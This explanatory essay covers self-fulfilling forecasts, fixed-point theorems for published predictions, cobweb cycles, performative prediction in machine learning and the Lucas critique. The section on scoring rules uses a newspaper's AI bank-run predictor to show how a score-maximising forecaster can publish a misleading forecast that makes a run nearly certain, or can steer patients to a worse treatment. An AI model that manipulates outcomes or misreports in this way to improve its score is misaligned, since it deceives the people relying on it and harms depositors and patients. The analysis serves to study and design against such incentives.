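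Cejka is right that social theories can in principle be tested despite reflexivity. But the test has to correct for people's reaction to the forecast, and that correction is only as good as the researcher's knowledge of the reaction.

### Predictions that come closer to the truth

Exact numerical predictions rarely come true, with or without an announcement, so Kopec's definitions are hard to apply to them. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, illustrates this difficulty using experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981, which measured how much of their own resources people would contribute to something that benefited the whole group. A strong version of the free-rider hypothesis predicted that nobody would contribute anything, since each person could enjoy the benefit without contributing. Average contributions were usually between 40 and 60 per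 cent, but graduate students in economics contributed only about 20 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about why economics students appear more self-interested than other people. Some studies suggest that self-interested people are more likely to choose economics, and others that economics courses make people more self-interested. If the courses are responsible, economists have made their assumption that people are self-interested more accurate by teaching it.

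Lowe simplifies the case to a single experiment. Researchers tell some participants about the prediction of zero, and they contribute 20 per cent, while the others contribute about 50. The prediction is false, so it is not strongly reflexive. It is barely even weakly reflexive, because the chance that everyone will give exactly nothing was already tiny and remains so. Yet many social scientists regard this kind of effect as a particularly clear example of a self-fulfilling theory.

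Lowe therefore asks whether using a theory has made the world fit it better than it otherwise would. He borrows the word *conformation* from the philosopher Helen Longino, who uses it for both truth and looser kinds of fit, such as a map's fit to the land. This comparison works well for a single number. For example, the prediction of zero was wrong by about 50 percentage points for people who had not heard it and by 20 for those who had. The comparison is harder to apply to a whole body of economic theory, because some parts may come to fit better and others worse. Lowe leaves open how to measure and weigh these changes.

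He also thinks recent debate has focused on the wrong issue, which is whether self-fulfilling theories threaten the idea that science describes an objective reality. Popper attributed a similar worry to the historicists. Lowe cites the philosopher Uskali Mäki's reply that economics is itself an activity within society, so its effects there are no surprise, and good social scientists will study them along with others. This is convincing. The rumour about Millingville's bank helped cause the failure it described, and whether a rumour had such an effect is an ordinary question of fact.

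Lowe finds more promise in three questions that Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton raised about economics and other social sciences. They asked what responsibility researchers have for the effects of their theories, how to test a theory when its own influence may make it look true, and what follows if rival theories would each come true once people accepted them. In Merton's story, either forecast, "the bank will fail" or "the bank is safe", would come true if enough depositors believed it. Its success would therefore be poor evidence for the theory behind it, and an economist who chose which forecast to announce would partly be deciding what happened to the bank.

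### What a researcher can do

The simplest precaution is to keep the forecast secret. An economist can give a colleague a sealed forecast of the wheat price before farmers sow and open it after the harvest. If the price matches, publication of the forecast can't be the reason. But she can't warn anyone with a secret forecast, and she may find it hard to justify silence if she expects a bank to fail. Secrecy is also of little use if she has already published her theory because, as Harel points out, people can sometimes work out a theory's predictions for themselves.

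A forecaster can measure the effect of announcing a forecast by choosing at random who hears it. Biggs describes how medical researchers do something similar with painkillers. They give the drug openly to one group and secretly, through a drip, to another. Both groups receive the same drug, so any difference in their pain comes from knowing about it.

An economist could send her wheat forecast to farmers in randomly chosen districts and compare how much wheat they sow with how much the other farmers sow. If all the farmers sell in one market, she could not measure the effect on the price in the same way, because when the farmers who heard the forecast grow less, the price changes for everyone. She would have to compare several separate markets, announcing the forecast in only some of them.

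Experimenters also have trouble controlling what people believe. In an experiment on caffeine that Biggs cites, researchers gave one group a placebo and told them so, but a third of them thought they had received caffeine. People who expect researchers to deceive them may similarly ignore a forecast they would have acted on in ordinary life. Biggs therefore treats the effects found in such experiments as minimum estimates.

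Another approach is to vary what the forecast says. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied what happens when people learn the scores an algorithm has given them. The scores were fundamentally wrong, yet people's behaviour moved towards them, so accuracy can't explain the match. This method separates the effect of a prediction from its accuracy, but an economist couldn't responsibly use it to test a theory of bank runs, because that would mean announcing that a sound bank was about to fail.

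Researchers who can neither hide a forecast nor control who hears it have to use records to estimate how people reacted to it. Harel suggests comparing a theory's predictions from before and after people came to believe it. If an economist's price forecasts were accurate while she kept them private but failed once farmers relied on them, the farmers' reaction may have caused the failure. Harel prefers this test to asking what would have happened without publication, which nobody can observe.

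His comparison is useful, but that question remains. A drought in the year of publication could also have raised the price and made the forecast fail. To separate the two causes, the economist has to estimate what the price would have been if she had published nothing. She could look at how much farmers sowed, since they made that choice before the drought, or at wheat prices in a separate market where nobody had heard the forecast.

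Economic historians face a similar problem with bank runs, since they seldom know what depositors believed. According to Biggs, they test how well a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks predict whether it failed. Panic is a plausible explanation for the failures that these factors do not predict. This method can overstate the effect of panic, because some of those banks may have had weaknesses that do not appear in the records.

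Estimates from past reactions are useful only if people keep reacting in much the same way. Northcott (2022), in *Reflexivity and fragility*, asks whether reflexivity matters more for scientific method than *fragility*, which is roughly the tendency of causal and other relations to hold only intermittently or briefly. Fragility seems to be the greater obstacle to testing theories. If farmers always sow a tenth less wheat after a glut forecast, an economist can measure this and allow for it when she tests her theory of prices, whether or not she could publish a forecast that stayed correct. If they sow a fifth less one year and ignore the forecast the next, she cannot work out from their past reactions how much of this year's error the announcement caused.

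## Can a forecaster allow for the reaction and still be right?

If farmers always sow a tenth less wheat after a glut forecast, an economist who knows this could build it into her forecast. She would publish the price she expects once farmers have read her figure, rather than the price she would expect if she published nothing. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that forecasters could not escape the problem, because any economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself.

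If the economist corrects her figure for the farmers' reaction, the farmers then react to the corrected figure, so she seems to need endless corrections. *The Predictability of Social Events*, a 1954 paper on prices by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that she can often avoid this. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, published a similar argument about elections in the same year.

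### An election forecast that allows for its readers

Some voters may move towards the candidate they expect to win, which is a bandwagon effect, and others towards the one they expect to lose, which is an underdog effect. Suppose a pollster privately expects Smith to get 52% of the vote. She also knows that for every point by which a published forecast puts Smith above 50%, a bandwagon effect will add a fifth of a point to his share. If P is the forecast she publishes, the outcome is given by the reaction function

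R(P) = 0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5).

If she publishes 52%, Smith gets 52.4%, and her forecast is slightly too low. To be right she needs a fixed point, a forecast for which R(P) = P. Setting P equal to 0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5) gives 0.8P = 0.42, so P = 0.525, and she will be right if she publishes 52.5%.

With an underdog effect of the same size, the plus sign before 0.2 becomes a minus. Publishing 52% now gives Smith 51.6%, and the correct forecast is about 51.7%.

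The pollster solves an equation, then publishes once. The philosopher Roger Buck misread the theorem, thinking it depended on a series of corrected forecasts settling on some value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this "an admittedly tempting mistake". If the underdog effect took one and a half points from Smith for every point the forecast gave him above 50%, repeated corrections would move further from the answer each time, yet a forecast of 50.8% would still come true.

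### Why a correct forecast has to exist

The theorem doesn't depend on the reaction following a straight line. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's argument by drawing a square. Its horizontal side shows every possible forecast from 0 to 100%, and its vertical side shows every possible result. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right contains all the points where forecast and result agree.

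At the left edge of the graph, the forecast is 0%. Nobody can get less than 0% of the vote, so the reaction function starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecast is 100%, and nobody can get more than that, so the line ends on or below the diagonal. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point matches the result.

The argument needs two conditions. The reaction must be continuous, so that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result must also stay within fixed limits, as vote shares always do but prices may not. If sellers always charged a dollar more than the published price, R(P) would equal P + 1, and no forecast could be right.

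For forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the shares of five candidates, Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) notes that the theorem's conditions are quite weak, but it proves only that a fixed point exists. There may be other fixed points, and people may not return to this one after a disturbance.

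This refutes the claim that a published forecast must always falsify itself. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions" (quoted in Palacio-Vera 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). That conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a pollster can know that a correct forecast exists without being able to find it.

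### Whole votes and sudden reactions

The Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon could not validly treat votes as continuous, since people cast whole votes. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even about what is possible, and he thought the proof unnecessary because published election forecasts had already come true. In *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* (1984), he complained more broadly that such modelling is popular partly because of the prestige mathematics earned in physics.

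The forecasts that succeeded in the past may have come true only because few voters reacted to them, so the proof is still needed. But it applies only if the reaction is continuous and bounded, and someone still has to find out whether a real electorate reacts that way.

Aubert is right that when votes are counted in whole numbers, a correct forecast may not exist. Imagine 1,001 voters, of whom 500 are certain to choose Smith and 500 Jones, while the last voter always votes against whoever the forecast puts ahead. If the pollster forecasts 500 votes for Smith, Smith gets 501, and if she forecasts 501, he gets 500. Every possible forecast is wrong, and these two also get the winner wrong.

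Because votes come in whole numbers, there may be no forecast that exactly matches the result it produces. But if changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast will always be within one vote of the result. An error that small matters only when the race is almost tied.

The problem is worse if many voters change their minds at the same forecast figure. Suppose Smith will get 57% if the forecast puts him below 55%, but at 55% or above some of his supporters decide he is safe and cast a protest vote, which cuts his share to 53%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least two points. In the drawing, the line drops from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

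A sudden upward jump still leaves at least one correct forecast. If a forecast of 55% or more attracted voters and raised Smith's share from 53% to 57%, both 53% and 57% would be correct forecasts. The reaction line must pass from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump can't take it across in that direction. Simon's conclusion therefore holds for sudden bandwagon effects, but not for every sudden underdog effect. In a large electorate, even sudden underdog effects may matter little, because some of Smith's supporters will relax at 53% and others only at 60%, which makes the combined reaction more gradual.

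The cosmologist John Barrow revived the objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He wanted to explain why Simon seemed to contradict general theorems by Popper and Donald MacKay, which Barrow took to forbid such predictions. The economist Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed Barrow's book in *Taking it to the limits* (*Times Higher Education*), held that such philosophical claims do not invalidate what social science has established about self-consistent beliefs.

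Barrow is right about one person who must choose between two options, but Simon's theorem is about the combined vote of many people. The theorem is also consistent with Popper's argument that a machine can't predict its own complete future state, because a pollster has to predict only one number.

### The forecaster has to know the reaction

The forecaster has to know R to find the fixed point. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, Palacio-Vera points out, this means knowing every equation that describes the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. The price depends on what suppliers expect, and their expectations depend on the forecast, so the correct forecast depends on how far they believe it.

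Suppose, for example, that the price of a tonne of wheat is $300 minus half the price farmers expected when they sowed. Farmers who hear no forecast expect last year's price of $240, so they sow a lot of wheat and the price falls to $180. An economist who knows all this forecasts $180 privately. If she publishes a forecast, farmers move their expected price towards it, and they move it further the more they believe her.

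| How far farmers move towards her figure | Price if she publishes $180 | Forecast that comes true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | $180 | $180 |
| Half-way | $195 | $192 |
| All the way | $210 | $200 |

If she publishes $200 because she expects farmers to believe her completely, but they adjust only half as much as she expected, the price will be $190. Her forecast is wrong because she misjudged how much farmers trust her, even though she understands the wheat market perfectly.

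Getting the direction of the reaction wrong can be worse than ignoring the reaction. Suppose the pollster expects a bandwagon effect and publishes 52.5%, but voters favour the underdog and Smith gets 51.5%. The pollster misses by one point. If she had published her private forecast of 52%, she would have missed by only 0.4 points.

Knowing how readers will react may not be enough if they can learn more from the forecast than what it predicts. J. S. Jordan studied this problem in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), using a model of trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

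This could happen, for example, if a forecast reveals the size of the harvest. Suppose a large harvest and a small one are equally likely, and only the forecaster knows which is coming. If grain dealers don't find out, wheat will cost $180 after a large harvest and $220 after a small one. If they do, they will buy grain to store when the harvest is large and sell stored grain when it is small, until the price is $200 in both cases.

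If the forecaster announces $180 in good years and $220 in bad ones, dealers can work out the harvest from her figure, and the price will be $200. If she announces $200 every year, dealers learn nothing, and the price will be $180 or $220. Announcing $199 and $201 won't help, because dealers can work out the harvest from any difference between the two figures. The reaction therefore isn't continuous, so the 1954 theorem doesn't apply. She can still be right on average if she ignores what she knows about the harvest and forecasts $200 every year. That fits Jordan's exception for forecasts based on very little data, but such a forecast is of little use to anyone who wants to know about this year.

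### When several forecasts would come true

A forecaster who knows the reaction exactly may find that more than one forecast is correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts how likely a bank run is. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the actual probability becomes

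f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so any of these three forecasts makes itself correct. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because it would reassure enough depositors to reduce the chance of a run to about 25%.

As with the rumour about Merton's bank, accuracy can't settle which forecast to publish. An editor's published forecast of 90% would be accurate, but she could have published an equally accurate forecast that made a run far less likely.

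Only one forecast is correct if the reaction is always weak enough. In the election example, changing the forecast by ten points changes the result by two. Two correct forecasts ten points apart would need results ten points apart, which this reaction can't produce. The same reasoning applies whenever the result changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of any change in the forecast.

Palacio-Vera traces such differences to how people respond to one another. In his model, "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Bank depositors are trackers, while drivers choosing between two routes are hermits. Each person has a threshold for acting. For example, a depositor might leave her money in the bank only if she expects at least 70% of the others to do so, and a driver might take route A only if she expects fewer than half the others to take it. After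 each round, people compare their expectations with what happened and adjust them.

If everyone is a tracker, almost any outcome can sustain itself. A private forecast is generally impossible, because the outcome depends on expectations that may change abruptly. But a public forecast will come true if everybody believes it, because it creates the expectations that produce the outcome. This reverses Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that private prediction is the main difficulty.

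Trackers who only partly believe a forecast can make it false. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces that seven-eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half whatever she announces. Her private prediction of seven-sixteenths would be right, but he concludes that no public forecast can be correct here. However, if the share is always half the announced figure, a public forecast that nobody will cooperate would come true, because half of zero is zero. This is consistent with the 1954 theorem, which implies that a correct public forecast exists in this case.

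If the group includes a significant proportion of hermits, the outcome usually settles at a level that depends on people's thresholds rather than their expectations. A forecast of that level will eventually be correct, even if few people believed it at first, so the forecaster doesn't need to know how credible she is. The exception is a group that consists only of hermits who fully correct their errors each time. For example, if too many drivers take route A on Monday, too many will take route B on Tuesday, and the traffic will never settle.

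This result is more useful for rush-hour traffic than for elections, because drivers choose a route every morning and can learn from their mistakes. A forecast that would eventually have come true doesn't help in an election, where voters choose only once. Even for traffic, as Palacio-Vera says, the outcome has to settle before the conditions behind it change. His model also leaves out group-level threshold effects, so it doesn't cover cases in which a forecast above a certain level triggers a sudden response.

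### An outbreak that nobody can forecast correctly

Governments often respond to forecasts in this way. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified Covid-19 outbreak. A forecaster publishes the probability of a large number of cases. If the probability is above one half, policy makers impose social distancing, which is certain to prevent the outbreak. Otherwise they do nothing, and the outbreak is certain to happen.

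Policy makers act only if the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% leads to distancing, which makes the true probability zero. If the forecast is 20%, or even 50%, they do nothing and the true probability is 100%. Giving odds therefore doesn't help the forecaster, because the policy makers act like the box that always lights up in the other colour.

The forecaster could be right if the response were more gradual. If policy makers tightened restrictions steadily as the forecast rose, so that a forecast of P reduced the probability of an outbreak to 1 − P, then a forecast of 50% would be correct. The forecaster fails in the original example because the policy makers' response changes abruptly at a forecast of 50%.

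Boeken and colleagues propose that she publish a conditional forecast instead, with one probability for each response. In their example, she says a large outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Policy makers compare the two figures and impose distancing, few people fall ill, and her forecast is correct. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for several scenarios of future air pollution.

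This is a conditional prediction of the kind Popper recommended. A government can act on it without making it false, but publishing it can still change the outcome of each response, as with the black-market warning.

Boeken and colleagues show that, to avoid this problem, a conditional forecast must affect the outcome only through the response it names. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home voluntarily, the number of cases without official distancing will depend on the forecast itself. The forecaster can deal with this by giving separate forecasts for different combinations of official measures and voluntary behaviour, but this requires more data and knowledge.

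There must also be no hidden factor that affects both the response and the outcome. Suppose officials watch hospital admissions as well as the forecast. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, admissions were probably already alarming, whereas after a severe forecast they may impose it even when admissions are normal. The number of cases to expect under the same distancing measures then depends on which forecast came before them.

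When both requirements hold, exactly one conditional forecast is correct, and it stays correct after it is published. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If a forecaster has only a diagram of what influences what, and the diagram doesn't meet the requirements, she can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists, because at least one reaction that fits the diagram would leave her without one.

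Conditional forecasts are less useful to people who need to know what will actually happen. A hospital manager who has to hire nurses for next month wants to know how many patients will come. If she gets two figures, one for each possible government policy, she still has to guess which policy the government will choose. Short-term forecasts can help her. Boeken and colleagues cite Covid-19 forecasters who limited their forecasts to periods too short for new measures to have much effect on cases.

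### Paying for an honest forecast

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may do better by publishing a different one. Employers and forecasting tournaments often judge forecasters by a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and outcome into a score. A common one, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the probability she gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If she says f and the true probability is p, her expected penalty is

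(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures how far her forecast is from the truth, and the second how unpredictable the event is. If she can't influence the event, she can reduce only the first part, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. But if her forecast changes p, she can also reduce her penalty by making the event more predictable.

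In the bank-run example, a forecaster who cared only about her Brier score would overstate the danger and very probably destroy the bank. A correct forecast of 10% or 90% has an expected penalty of 0.09, and a correct forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the formula given by Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the probability of a run rises to 94.6% and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, the lowest available.

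Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For any such rule, there are reactions for which only one forecast is correct but an incorrect forecast would score better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the reaction varies, an intermediate forecast that gets the best score is almost never correct.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a specially designed scoring rule can keep the error as small as one likes. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. In the paper's example, a human expert would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction of a given strength.

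Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive to mislead. In a medical version of an example adapted by Boeken and colleagues, treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B a quarter, and a patient will choose whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely says that A cures only 20%, the patient chooses B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because the forecast for B is accurate and the patient never takes A.

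Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule can prevent this kind of manipulation for every way people might respond to a conditional forecast. They offer two remedies that go beyond ordinary rules.

The first approach is to give the forecaster a stake in the result. If she earns one point whenever the patient is cured, she expects half a point for steering the patient to A and a quarter of a point for steering the patient to B, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. Her employer can add a bonus for accuracy, as long as it is smaller than what she would expect to lose by steering the patient to the worse treatment. This works when the patient reliably follows the forecast and the employer knows roughly how much better the best option is than the others. It is less helpful when people disagree about which result is best, as a bank's depositors and its competitors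 might.

The second remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for choosing a predictable event. If several patients receive each treatment, the employer can compare the forecast cure rate with the observed one and correct for chance variation. For n patients with an observed cure rate q, the penalty is

(q − f)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error in the forecast, without the part that measures unpredictability. The forecaster therefore no longer gains by steering patients towards B. But if nobody takes A, she doesn't lose by it either, because her false forecast for A is never tested. To penalise that forecast, doctors would have to give A to some patients whatever she forecast.

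## Why must forecasts that affect their subject be revised again and again?

A pollster who knows exactly how voters will react to a forecast can solve an equation and publish the right figure the first time. Most forecasters don't know how people will react, so they publish a figure, see what happens and correct the next forecast, and each correction sets off a new reaction.

### Two runs of corrections

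Suppose an agricultural office forecasts the price of a tonne of potatoes every spring. A high forecast leads farmers to plant more, which lowers the price. If the office publishes P, the autumn price in dollars is

R(P) = 150 − 0.5P.

The fixed point is 100, but nobody at the office knows the rule. Each spring the office publishes last autumn's price. The table shows what happens if the office's first forecast is 60. It also shows a case where farmers react more strongly, so that R(P) = 250 − 1.5P, and the first forecast is 90. The fixed point in that case is also 100.

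| Year | Forecast (weak reaction) | Price | Forecast (strong reaction) | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 90 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 90 | 115 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 105 | 77.5 | 133.75 |
| 4 | 105 | 97.5 | 133.75 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 101.25 | 49.4 | 175.9 |

With the weak reaction, each forecast is half as far from 100 as the one before, so the corrections soon become too small to matter. With the strong reaction, each forecast is one and a half times as far from 100 as the one before, although the office started much closer. The sixth price would be negative, so the rule would have to break down by then.

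If a one-dollar change in the forecast moved the price by one dollar the other way, the forecasts would alternate between 90 and 110 forever. Economists know these patterns from markets without a forecaster, where farmers expect last year's price to continue. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) distinguishes the same three cases of shrinking, growing and constant swings. The theorem is named after the web-like pattern the swings make on a graph of supply and demand.

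A self-fulfilling reaction has the same limit. If a forecast that is ten dollars too high makes the price six dollars too high, the errors shrink with each revision. If it makes the price twelve dollars too high, the errors grow, always in the same direction.

So an office that publishes the last price as its next forecast will stop revising only if the reaction is weak enough. It could instead move only half-way from its old forecast to the new price. Even with the strong reaction, its forecasts would then go 90, 102.5, 99.4, 100.2 and settle near 100. But smaller corrections don't make a self-fulfilling forecast settle when the reaction is too strong. If a forecast that is ten dollars too high makes the price twelve dollars too high, moving half-way makes the next forecast eleven dollars too high.

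The office could do better by keeping records. In the strong case, its forecast rose by 25 dollars between the first and second years and the price fell by 37.50, so each extra dollar in the forecast lowers the price by 1.50. The office could then work out the fixed point, 100 dollars, and publish it in the third year. In practice the weather also affects prices, so the office would need many years of records instead of two, and farmers would have to react in the same way throughout.

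### A forecast that is only slightly wrong

The economist K. W. Rothschild (1964), in *Cobweb Cycles and Partially Correct Forecasting*, studied how a public forecast affects a market of this kind. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that if the market is stable and the forecast is perfect, the price swings shrink until the price reaches equilibrium. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether people believe the forecast fully or only partly.

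Suppose the price of potatoes is 150 minus half the price farmers expect, and farmers expect a price midway between last year's price and the forecast an office publishes. Last year's price was 120. If the office publishes 100 every year, the price is 95 in the first year, 101.25 in the second and 99.7 in the third, and it approaches 100. If the office publishes 110 every year, the price is 92.5, then 99.4, then 97.7, and it approaches 98.

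The harm is small here, since a forecast that is ten dollars too high moves the final price by only two dollars. But an office that made a different mistake every year would keep changing the price even if the weather and the demand for potatoes stayed the same. If it took these price changes as signs that the market had changed, it would keep revising its forecasts in response to its own errors.

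### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Banks, hospitals and websites now make many predictions with computer models, which they update much as the office updates its forecast. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets so that the predictions best fit past data. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges her more interest. The higher payments make her more likely to default, and the bank then includes her case in the data for its next model.

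In 2020 the computer scientists Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, together with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, stated this problem mathematically and named it *performative prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. D, the *distribution map*, works like the reaction function R, but it gives the pattern of characteristics and outcomes across a whole population instead of a single number.

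The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model:

1. Use the current model, θ, and let people react to it.
2. Collect the resulting data, D(θ).
3. Find the parameters that give the smallest average error on those data.
4. Replace the old model with the new one and start again.

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives back the same model. Such a model is a fixed point of retraining, so an institution that has found one no longer needs to retrain.

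Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

When the model's parameters change, the data shift by at most the sensitivity, ε, times the size of that change. The other two numbers describe the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the closer the new model stays to the old one when the data shift a little. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below one.

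The potato forecasts are a special case. If the office measures its error by the squared difference between forecast and price, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The sensitivity ε is 0.5 in the run that converges and 1.5 in the run that diverges.

A weak reaction isn't always enough to make retraining settle, however. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is a straight line, so the computer always picks the most extreme parameter available. The retrained model then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, for any ε above zero. Retraining can also settle when the condition is broken, because a population may react strongly to some models but only weakly to those near the stable one.

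Retraining can also go on forever if an institution acts only above a risk threshold, as the policy makers in the Covid-19 example did. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses the example of hospitals that predict which patients will soon return after discharge, so that staff can help them. Suppose 40% of patients return if the hospital does nothing and 10% return if a nurse visits them, and the hospital sends nurses when the predicted risk is above 30%. A model trained on old records predicts 40%, nurses visit, and 10% return. After retraining on the new records, the model predicts 10%, nobody visits, and 40% return. Conditional forecasts would end this cycle too.

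### A stable model may not have the smallest error

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest average error when each model is tested on the data that it produces itself. An optimal model usually differs from a stable one. A stable model has a smaller average error than any other model on the data that the stable model produces, but another model might do better still on the different data that it would produce.

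One of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can be retold about a school. If the school predicts a 50% chance of passing an exam for everyone, pupils in group A have a 60% chance and pupils in group B have a 40% chance. Predictions affect confidence, so a pupil's real chance rises or falls by a fifth of a point for each point the prediction is above or below 50%.

| Model | Prediction for A | Real chance for A | Prediction for B | Real chance for B | Average squared error |
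| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 0.2333 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated by more than three points, but they push the two groups further apart, which makes the results easier to predict. They also lower group B's pass rate. The word "optimal" is therefore misleading for anyone who cares about the pupils or about honest forecasts. A forecaster paid by a scoring rule is tempted to exaggerate in the same way.

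The choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters less when people react weakly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too fast with the data, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most a constant multiple of ε. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that stable models are easier to verify. An institution can check that a model is stable by retraining it once on its own data, but to check that it is optimal, the institution would have to know how every other possible model would perform after people had reacted to it.

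### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume that people have finished reacting before the institution retrains its model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that reacting may take hours for drivers who follow a navigation app but years for loan applicants. They describe a newer version of the theory, by Brown and colleagues, in which the data depend on the previous data as well as the current model.

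Slow reactions can make retraining steadier. If only half of the population responds to each new forecast and the rest stay as they were, this has the same effect as the potato office correcting its forecast half-way, and even the strong reaction settles. But the institution also has to wait longer to see its model's effects, and meanwhile it uses a model with avoidable errors.

The lack of real data is a bigger problem. To record a distribution map, researchers would have to put many different models into use and observe how people reacted to each. This would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of nobody who has done it. Most experiments combine a real data set with an invented rule for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records but assumed that applicants would change their details according to a formula. Such experiments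 can confirm that the mathematics works, but not that a real population reacts weakly enough for retraining to settle.

An institution's own records may not help either. If a school district has always used the same model, its records contain no pupils with the same marks but different predictions, so it can't compare what happens to them. Lin and Zrnic, whose method the survey describes, suggest deliberately using a range of models, estimating the distribution map from the results, and then calculating the best model. This is a larger version of the potato office's use of its records, and it needs the same assumption, that people will keep reacting as they did while the institution collected the data.

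Perdomo and colleagues state this assumption openly. In their theory, using the same model at two different times must produce the same data.

### When people learn how forecasts are made

The farmers in the potato example are slow to learn. Under the strong reaction, they see a forecast of 90 followed by a price of 115, then a forecast of 115 followed by a price of 77.5, and they still take the next forecast at face value. A farmer who noticed the pattern would plant more when the forecast was low. Poitras, a finance professor at Simon Fraser University in Canada, traces how economists' theories of these price cycles changed. Economists first assumed that farmers expect last year's price, then that farmers gradually correct their expectations, and finally that farmers have *rational expectations*, meaning they make the best forecast they can from the information they have.

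Learning of this kind can end the revisions. If all the potato farmers came to expect a price of 100 whatever the office published, the price would be 100, and the office could forecast 100 without having to revise it. But learning can also destroy a pattern that forecasters and governments rely on.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that this was happening to the statistical models governments used to choose economic policies. The people who ran these models constantly refitted them. If a model's forecasts had recently been too high, for example, they lowered a constant in its equations by the average error. Lucas thought this produced good short-term forecasts, but he argued that the models needed so much adjustment partly because their equations described people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. When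 the government changes how it makes policy, people change their decisions, and the old equations no longer fit.

One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies believed it was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five. Companies that know this will hurry to buy while they can. He roughly calculated that such a credit would raise the amount of machinery companies want about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit of the same size.

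### Inflation and unemployment

The best-known case is the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages from 1861 to 1957 tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation.

Suppose that the unemployment rate is really

5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

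with every figure in per cent. For years inflation has varied a little around 2%, and people expect 2%. Statisticians who look at the records will find that unemployment equals 6 minus half the inflation rate, and they will forecast that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%.

The government tries 6% inflation, and in the first year unemployment is 3%, as forecast. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment goes back to 5%. The statisticians refit their equation and find that unemployment is now 8% minus half the inflation rate. Under the new equation, getting unemployment down to 3% would take 10% inflation. If the government tries that too, people will learn to expect 10%, and the statisticians will have to revise their equation again.

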